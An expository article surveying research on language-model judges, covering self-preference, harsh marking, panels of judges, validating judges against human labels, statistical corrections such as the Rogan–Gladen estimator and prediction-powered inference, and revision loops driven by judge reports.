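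A score of 0.4 does not by itself show favouritism, because GPT-4's summary may have been the better one. Checking this requires an outside opinion. If people prefer GPT-4's summaries 55% of the time and GPT-4 prefers them 65% of the time, the extra ten percentage points need an explanation other than quality.

Language-model judges may prefer their own writing because it is especially familiar to them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and not only to whether a model from the same family wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, using a judge from another company helps only to the extent that its model writes differently from the one being judged.

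Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce judges' self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

Self-preference is easiest to recognise when the competing text is known to be better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has suitable examples from testing models on its staff's work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of the rubric items that a human employee's work would have to meet. Asked for a graphic in the house style, with many examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information in it, whereas an Epoch designer's chart was clean and simple. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two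 in the title, met the standard for employees on such tasks.

By Epoch's standard, which reflects one organisation's ideas about charts, the designer's chart is better than the model's. If the model saw both and preferred its own, quality by that standard couldn't explain the choice. The model might favour its own work because it is its own, or it might like crowded charts, whoever draws them. Asking it to judge another company's output against the same human-made chart would help to distinguish these explanations.

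*CLIN* (2026) includes a similar check in its dataset of 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Five people rated every text, so their ratings can show whether a judge scores the model-written half higher than people do. Judges don't always rate their own output highest, though. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a Llama model comparatively highly, and several judges often preferred o3.

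### Telling a bias from a taste

Essays have no answer key, so a judge's preference can't be wrong in the way a date can. A developer can instead test the judge by changing one thing about an essay and seeing whether the verdict changes.

| Change to one of the pool essays | If the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Put it second instead of first | A bias, since no reader would defend it |
| Say that someone else wrote it | A bias, unless the task is to judge the author |
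| Repeat a paragraph in new words | Almost certainly a bias towards length |
| Rewrite it plainly with the same arguments | A taste in style, which may be part of the task |
| Remove one of its arguments | Usually a good reason |

People will argue about the fourth row. A teacher marking English essays should reward good prose, but a council reading submissions about the pool perhaps shouldn't. Whether to reward it depends on the purpose of the judging, so somebody has to decide before the judge starts.

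Comparing judges with people doesn't settle whether the judges are right either. In *DSArena*, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the human vote on 66–67% of the pairs of reports. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by the judges, but if a voter picks the report with nicer charts and the judge picks the one that justifies its statistics, a statistician might side with the judge. The judges' rankings of the agents matched the human ranking only loosely, so a leaderboard that replaced its voters with judges would recommend different agents.

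### An answer marked 1, 7 and 8

Experts with the same rubric can also disagree. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock Thai bar exam, which qualifies lawyers to practise, for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers out of 10. All had the question, the official answer and the exam's marking regulation.

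Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the candidate's conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. For a correct conclusion, "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1, "acceptable" reasoning 5 to 6 and "good" reasoning 7 to 8. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for people who act in good faith. That section is decisive in the official answer, but the regulation doesn't specify how many points a candidate should lose for leaving it out.

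| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

On C1, the three models' marks look like a sensible compromise, since all are close to the examiners' average of 5.3. All three models mentioned the missing section in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

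But the examiners disagreed about a rule. Examiner A thought an answer without the decisive section had no usable reasoning, while B and C thought it had good reasoning with a gap. The models put the answer in a category that no examiner had chosen. A mark of 5.5 therefore doesn't show that the answer is worth 5.5, or that the models weighed the two views and chose a mark in between. On C2 the missing section was the same, and two of the models gave a 7, as B and C did. Anyone who sees only the score also can't tell that the examiners disagreed. A candidate would surely want to know this, because with a pass at roughly half marks, A would fail the answer and B and C would pass it.

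Most of the wider panel leaned the same way, with 22 of the 26 models averaging 5 or more on the three disputed answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that no model reproduced A's reading, which slightly overstates the result. GPT-5.4 Nano scored two of the three answers 1 and 0.5, for much the same reason as A, and missed A's range only because it gave C1 a 5.5. The researchers also call agreement on the other 12 answers universal, though the models' averages on those answers ran from 4.7 to 7.4.

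The study is small, with one strict examiner and three disputed answers to one question. It can show that a real dispute may almost disappear when models replace examiners, but not how often this happens. The way developers choose judges would make it more likely, because a judge that agrees best with the average of these examiners will tend to side with B and C, who are two of the three. On all 15 answers, the three models in the table agreed with each other much better than the examiners did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36). On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75.

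How well a model did on the exam made little difference to how it marked the answers. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the examiners marked their answers without knowing that any candidate was a model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but as judges they gave the disputed answers similar average marks, 6.0 and 6.5. The judges could see the official answer, which probably helped the weaker model more.

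### Harsh marks for student essays

Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on nine sets of texts with human ratings, including ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. They gave the judges a rubric with five levels for each criterion. In September 2026 they ran three inexpensive language models and Jev, which returns probabilities but no text. In October they added Perplexity's Decider, the model similar to Jev from the RAGTruth comparison. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the human mark, which is the raters' average rounded to a whole level.

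| Judge | Exact matches on student essays |
|---|---|
| Jev | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider | 47.1% |
| Decider, scoring on a scale | 51.0% |
| One human rater against the others | 51.4% |

Three of the judges scored below the 20% expected from picking one of the five levels at random, because they were too strict. The human raters put 36.3% of their marks at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there.

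Rounding accounts for part of the gap between the Decider's marks and the human marks. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up the 46.8% of average human marks that fell halfway between two levels. The Decider's marks were on average 0.46 levels below the rounded human marks, but 0.23 below the unrounded ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. For example, the rubric's top level for grammar describes "native-like" writing, and a judge that applies this literally will seldom give a learner that level. To test this, they propose giving the judges sample essays for each level and removing the "native-like" label. The Decider counts against their explanation, since it used the same rubric and came close to a human rater. They have no explanation for its success.

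Judges have been strict elsewhere too, as in the fluency scores that Haldar and colleagues collected. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had experts and judges decide whether AI-written answers met the items on a rubric. When the experts found that an answer failed an item, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. Overall, the judges were stricter than the experts, probably because they gave less credit to answers that only partly met an item.

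A judge that marks essays a level too low may still rank two systems correctly, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know which one writes better essays. But the same error could keep a student who needs a 4 out of a course.

### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right

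0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78% of the time, and five such judges reach 84%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time and the developer has paid three times for one opinion.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges' mistakes overlap heavily. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets, including the student essays, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected when all the judges are strict, so they also calculated how often each model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human mark. The rate was 50.3%.

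The essays add little to that result, because the judges' shared strictness explains most of the errors they repeated there. Many of the other "errors" were matters of opinion. On the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. But judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous. Using each company's more expensive model hardly changed the share of repeated errors, which was 94.8%.

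As a result, pooling didn't help. Taking the median verdict of the judges never gave a significant improvement over the most accurate one. Two other tests point the same way:

- In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time. A vote among three judges agreed 69.2% of the time. The test used only 100 samples, so the vote may not really be worse.
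- In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges did worse than one small model, Qwen3-8B, after training on people's preferences. Eight more opinions about adverts were worth less than some data about what people actually think of them.

Some evidence favours panels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. These findings needn't conflict, because a panel can cancel only the faults its members don't share. Mixing judges from different companies should even out each judge's preference for its own company's model, but adding another strict judge won't correct a panel whose members are all too strict with learners.

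### Stories and slogans

Creative writing is a harder test for a judge, because qualities people value in it, such as surprise, are hard to write into a rubric. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' scores with people's scores on stories by models and by human authors. The judges did poorly on both kinds of story.

The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of story pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For surprise, the correlation was 0.01, so the judge's scores ordered about half the pairs as the readers did, which is no better than chance. Seven other qualities had correlations that were statistically significant but very weak.

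A correlation this low may not be entirely due to the judge. A story that surprises one reader may bore another who has read more detective novels, and no judge can match an average of ratings that are mostly noise. Either way, the scores are useless to a developer who wants to find surprising stories.

*Creativity Benchmark* found that judges' rankings of models typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and that the correlation varied with the judge and the type of prompt. Changing the judge often reordered the models. The paper advises against using judges to select or rank models for this kind of work. It recommends that anyone who still does so use several judges from different companies and report how much the judges disagree.

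WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to test judges more fairly by using pairs of texts that are equally long, grammatical and factually accurate. This is meant to remove differences that make human preferences hard to match. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 of these pairs in a larger test of judges. They cover 51 genres, from poetry and scriptwriting to advertising and humour, and more than 20 models wrote them.

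Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a common rubric, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the gap in scores was at least one point. A judge can't do well on such pairs by picking the longer text or spotting a grammatical error. But the filter removes pairs on which the professionals were split, so a judge's accuracy on this set will probably overstate its accuracy on ordinary stories.

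### What favours a judge

Human marking is also inconsistent. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which the organisers sent 166 papers to two independent committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Similarly, if a school hires ten people to mark 1,000 essays, each essay's mark will depend partly on who reads it. A language-model judge with a single prompt applies much the same standard to all the essays, although that standard may be strange.

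A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same item. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict both times on 71. Consistency also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

However, repeating a model's judgments is cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch had each judge decide about 5,000 questions, each on one criterion for one text. This cost roughly $2 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $4 with DeepSeek and $20 with Gemini. At those prices, a developer can run every comparison in both orders, add the padded and rewritten versions from the table above, and repeat it all with another company's model. Few people would read the same two essays eight times, and those who did would remember them from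 earlier readings.

Judges are also more useful when experts have specified in advance what to look for. RiceChem, a dataset in the same study, contains students' answers to chemistry questions and a checklist of the points each answer should include. The three language models agreed with the teaching assistants on 76–79% of these checks. That can't be compared directly with the essay results, because a check has two possible outcomes and an essay mark has five. But deciding whether an answer mentions a particular point is a much clearer task than deciding whether its grammar deserves a 3 or a 4.

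On the Thai exam, the models agreed with each other as well as the examiners did when the regulation and the official answer settled how to mark. On points that neither covered, one examiner gave a 1 and another gave an 8. If the Bar Council added a sentence on how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, examiners and models could both apply it, but the Council would first have to decide whether examiner A is right.

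## Testing the judge against people

The most direct way to find out how often a judge is wrong is to have people check some of the same texts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 sentences from news summaries and wants to know how many contain an unsupported claim. Testing the judge takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the sentences.
2. Have people label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
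3. Use part of the labelled sample to adjust the judge's prompt.
4. Freeze the prompt, run the judge on the rest of the sample and count its mistakes.

The sample has to be random because choosing sentences by the judge's verdict distorts the results. Suppose the judge flags 363 of the 1,000 sentences, 84 of them correctly, and misses 16 errors. A developer who labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged sentences would find about 12 errors in the first group and one in the second. The judge would appear to catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 44% of sound sentences, when the true figures are 84% and 31%. Weighting each group by its real size would fix this, but developers would have to remember how they chose the sentences.

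People who can see the judge's verdict tend to shift their own labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend films and products, lists this as one of its weaknesses, because its labelling form showed the verdict.

Tuning and testing need separate labels because a developer can keep rewording a prompt until it suits one set of examples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal changes as tuning, such as editing the prompt after reading a few disagreements.

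### Tuned on 540 texts, tested on 108

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, show why the separate test matters. They had nine models turn short lists of facts, some true and others altered or invented, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The models produced over 100,000 texts, far too many to read.

The researchers labelled 540 of the texts for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's scores. They then reworded the prompt to bring the scores of one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, closer to their own. After freezing the prompt, they labelled another 108 texts and compared five judges. The kappa in the table is weighted, so it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

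| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Exact matches | Kappa, 108 new texts | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 67.6% | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 66.7% | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 65.4% | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 54.8% | 0.350 | 48.1% |

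Four of the judges did about as well on the new texts as on the old ones. DeepSeek did much worse, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on it. They suspect the prompt fit the 540 texts too closely. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since 108 texts are too few to distinguish 48% exact matches from 55%.

The sample may also have been unfair to DeepSeek. The researchers used its early scores to choose the texts, so that the sample would include plenty of low scores. Texts chosen because DeepSeek scored them low will contain more than the usual share of its mistakes.

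The choice of judge affected the study's main result. Claude Opus 5 was too expensive to run on everything, so Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points in Kimi's scores, compared with 0.18 in DeepSeek's. Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because Kimi's leniency varied with whether the facts were altered. On the labelled texts, its scores were 0.35 points higher than the human ones when the facts were true and 0.16 higher when they were altered. That 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the 0.05-point drop.

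### A good result on one task may not carry over

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that it is risky for a developer to skip the labelling and rely on someone else's test of the same judge. They ran 11 models on their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, which contains more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets with human judgments. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average agreement with people. The last column estimates how well a single human rater agrees with the group.

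| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot replies in character (Persona Chat) | Rank correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |

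GPT-4o was nearly as good as a person on faithfulness and better on recipes, but on safety it agreed with people less than chance would predict (a negative kappa). Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive texts, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would bring kappa close to zero, so they can't explain the negative value.

The models agreed with non-experts more than with experts. They also did better on text written by people than on text written by models, which is what developers usually want to grade. Newer models probably do better overall, but a developer still can't assume that a judge tested on recipes will judge safety well.

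The texts people find difficult aren't a good guide to a judge's weak spots. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 small open models with the human raters of SummEval. They estimated the quality of each summary and the strictness of each rater, and called an item hard if its ratings strayed more than usual from what these estimates predicted.

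The models' and people's estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. Consistency was hard for the models to judge in 75% of summaries and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the models in 35% and for people in 57%. A developer who sends human reviewers only the summaries that look difficult may therefore miss many that models judge erratically.

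### Correcting the judge's count

When errors are rare, a judge's overall agreement with people can be high even if it misses most of the errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from BLiMP, a test made of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. About 5.5% of the pairs are faulty. Language models used as checkers agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

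To estimate how many errors a batch contains, a developer needs the judge's recall and false-positive rate. As the first section explained, the share of items a judge flags is recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the true share of faulty items. Solving for *x* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

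Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences contain a real error. The table applies the formula to two judges, using the rates Kumar and colleagues measured for Gemini when it judged news summaries with and without the article. The last two rows show what happens if the developer's estimate of the false-positive rate is slightly wrong.

| | Judge with the article | Judge without the article |
|---|---|---|
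| Recall | 0.844 | 0.93 |
| False-positive rate | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Real errors flagged | 84 | 93 |
| Sound sentences flagged | 279 | 720 |
| Total flagged | 363 | 813 |
| Corrected error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected rate, false-positive rate 2 points too low | 13.2% | 22% |
| Corrected rate, false-positive rate 2 points too high | 6.5% | −6.4% |

With exact rates, the formula gives the right answer for both judges. But it divides by the gap between recall and the false-positive rate, so a smaller gap magnifies errors more. The gap is 0.534 for the judge with the article and 0.13 for the judge without it. An error of two points can double the second judge's estimate or turn it negative.

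Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.80 to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,500 sentences that people have labelled as sound. That is more than the whole batch, so the developer might as well have people read all of it.

The correction also applies only to the total. Fewer than one in four of the first judge's 363 flags are real errors, and the formula does not identify which ones.

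### When the correction goes wrong

The formula can produce impossible values when there are very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates for film recommendations was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The formula also can't correct the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault in conversations with an AI agent that handles transactions. In one test, the judge flagged nothing. If its false-positive rate is also zero, the formula returns zero however low the recall is, even if the conversations contain many faults.

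Lee and colleagues showed that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused on a new batch of texts, even if those texts contain more or fewer errors, as long as the judge responds to good and bad texts as it did before. That condition can fail when the topic or the writer changes.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it by having Mistral Large judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in multiple subjects. On maths, the gap between the judge's recall and its false-positive rate was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology, the gap was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The table shows several estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points of accuracy.

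| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

Gemma was better at biology, but the judge favoured Qwen, and the correction with shared rates made the error far worse. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a developer would have been confident, wrongly, that Qwen was better. Measuring the rates separately removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

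Researchers sometimes have to apply a judge's error rates to kinds of text on which they weren't measured. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a test, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments written by two people, which the test had not included. They call the assumption that the rates hold for those pairs plausible but untested. Even for the kinds of pairs tested, three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

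Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by a small number. People label a random sample from the batch, and the developer adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's to the judge's overall result:

estimate = judge's rate on the whole batch + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 36.3% of the batch. On the sample that people also checked, it flags 38%, while people find errors in 11%. The estimated error rate for the batch is then 36.3 + (11 − 38) = 9.3%. A refined version of this estimate gives the judge less weight when its flags correlate weakly with the human labels.

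In Fiedler's tests, the refined version was the most reliable of the methods, but a bad judge could still distort its results. On biology, it ranked the right model first but put its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It also needs new labels for each model. Lee and colleagues found that the basic version becomes biased if the share of errors in the labelled sample differs from the share in the batch.

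### How many labels to collect

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition that a study compares, and advises against any correction with fewer than 15. But in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labels, half for correct answers and half for incorrect ones.

A developer who has human labels should check whether the judge improves the estimate. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 sentences, chosen at random, and find errors in 10%. As an estimate for all 1,000, that figure has a margin of plus or minus about 4 points. If the developer instead uses the labels to measure the error rates of the judge that sees the article, and then corrects the judge's count, the margin grows to about 13 points.

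With a more accurate judge, correcting the judge's count can be better than using the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when 10% of items are faulty, the judge has to catch about 93% of the faulty items and correctly pass about 93% of the sound ones. When half of the items are faulty, about 85% of each is enough. These thresholds assume that the judge can check an unlimited number of texts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

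Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels they are worth once the judge's verdicts are added:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − *r*² × (1 − human labels / all items))

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge and the human labels. With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and an *r*² of 0.6, the result is 116, so the judge more than doubles the value of the labels. Arawjo suggests aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. For the judge with the article in the example above, *r*² is only 0.11, so 200 labels would be worth about 220.

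A developer can also have people rate more of the kinds of text on which the judge is hardest to predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to plan such a study.

Arawjo argues that the correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In a simulated example, a student tests whether new instructions improve an AI interview coach. The new instructions improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter, and the judge favors longer answers. These effects cancel out, so the judge scores the two versions equally. The judge's agreement with the human labels is high (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so the student sees no sign of the error. In another simulation, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a "significant" difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

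### When a judge may replace an annotator

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so it is fair to expect a judge to agree with them only as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets each human annotator aside in turn and compares how well the judge and that person match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons, with a small allowance because it is cheaper than a human annotator.

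This requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It takes three human labels for each item and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well they agree. It then replaces one label with the judge's and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data, and the judge passes if the results show with 95% confidence that disagreement rose by less than 10%.

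On SummEval, for example, the human labels had an alpha of 0.60, so alpha had to stay at or above 0.56 when the judge's label replaced a human one. It rose to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's label and fell to 0.52 with GPT-5.6 Luna's.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when each model could use its best prompt, a generous measure because some models had up to five chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. As in JUDGE-BENCH, results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none did on four other datasets, including one about persuasion.

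Models that passed the test with 300 items often also passed with about 100, each with at least three human labels. One dataset had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the test gave sensible results. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing means the judge can take one of three places on a panel. It doesn't show that three copies of the judge could replace the whole panel, because agreement among the copies wouldn't be evidence that they were right. A judge that always sides with the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority's view, as the models largely did on the Thai bar exam. And if people hardly agree, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2.

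### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but some texts have no obvious label. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts such cases in the "benign" and "questionable" categories mentioned earlier. A questionable statement is one that people might reasonably classify differently, such as the claim that the Harwick residents were protesting against the closure.

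Most of the 11 annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations. In the first round, when they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion, their alpha was 0.75 on summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly faulty. Alpha fell to 0.68 when the researchers included benign cases and counted them as acceptable, and to 0.58 when they also added questionable cases as a separate category.

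How researchers count these cases can change which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added benign information. If only unwanted additions count, 49% of its summaries were faulty, and it ranks fourth of ten models. If all three kinds count, 84% were faulty, and it drops to joint seventh. GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from second, at 44%, to first, at 62%. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. That choice also helps explain why none of the detectors they tested had a balanced accuracy above 58%.

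Human labels can also be consistently too lenient, since annotators tend to pass a summary if most of its sentences are sound. The size of the problem varies between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of their judges flagged a sentence in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on one benchmark, 7% and 14% on two others, and 40% on the fourth.

Annotators' errors carry over into any correction based on their labels. If 20 of 100 summaries they labelled faithful contain an unsupported sentence, a perfect judge will appear to have a false-positive rate of 20%. A developer who used that rate to correct the judge's count of unfaithful summaries would add the annotators' mistakes to an accurate count.

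One remedy is to have people recheck the cases where models disagree with the labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues did this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), using GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and a smaller dataset, QAGS-C. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. They could see the label, along with each model's verdict, the reason it gave and the words it marked as unsupported.

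| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Original label overturned | 22 | 78 |
| Both models disagreed with the label | 21 | 63 |
| Reviewers sided with both models | 15 | 55 |

In 56 of the 78 SummEval reversals, the reviewers found an unsupported claim in a summary labeled as having none. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found. The reviewers didn't accept every complaint, though. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the label, they agreed with it in only 4 of 22 cases across both datasets.

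Still, the study doesn't show whether the models' arguments helped reviewers check the labels better or just persuaded them. The reviewers read the arguments before deciding, and no comparison group reviewed the same cases without them. They also didn't review summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. Reviewers could avoid the first problem by deciding each case before seeing the models' arguments, and the second by also reviewing a random sample of undisputed cases.

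### Screening judges without labels

Sometimes a developer has no human labels, for example because the experts are too busy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to narrow down the candidate judges before asking experts for their time. The paper tests the method on an AI coach for dental-hygiene students, with five judges scoring the coach's feedback on seven criteria.

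The developer first decides which criteria a judge can score and looks for missing, invalid or constant scores. The developer then checks whether judges that run on local computers score like commercial ones, and whether any judge favours its own model family. Finally, the developer checks whether the choice between two versions of the coach depends on the judge used.

These checks showed that some of the coach's replies had been cut off and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations that none of the other four reported. Two local judges passed the comparison with the commercial ones on six of the seven criteria. But passing only meant that the researchers couldn't detect a difference, and noisy data make differences harder to detect.

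None of this shows that the judges are accurate, because judges often make the same mistakes, as the panels in the previous section did. A judge that disagrees with all the others could be the only one that is right. Claude had also written the coach's training examples and the test scenarios, and no expert had checked them. The researchers have not yet carried out the method's last stage, in which dental-hygiene experts grade the coach's replies without seeing the judges' scores.

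## When systems revise or train on a judge's verdicts

Many systems act on a judge's verdicts, either by having a model rewrite its text or by training the model to score higher. A wrong verdict can then make the text worse, whereas it only makes a measurement inaccurate when a developer just reads the verdicts.

The simplest system of this kind is a revision loop:

1. A model writes a draft.
2. A judge reads the draft and reports what is wrong with it.
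3. The model uses the report to rewrite the draft.
4. The program stops if the judge has no complaints. Otherwise it sends the new draft back to the judge.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the Harwick article in at most 20 words, without commas. The model writes: "Harwick council will close its Mill Street pool in September and run free buses to the pool in Denby." This summary has 19 words and no commas. A judge that sees only the summary might reasonably complain that it needs a comma after "September" and doesn't explain why the pool is closing. If the model revises the summary to address both complaints, it will add a comma and exceed the word limit.

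### Reports that make the text worse

Kumar and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used IFEval, a public set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a compulsory keyword. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses, with 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and each model revised its own. A program then counted the requirements met, because a second judge might have made the same mistakes as the first and scored worse revisions as improvements.

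| What the model received | Requirements met after one revision | Requirements broken by the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% | 64 |
| No report, just a request to revise | 87% | 56 |
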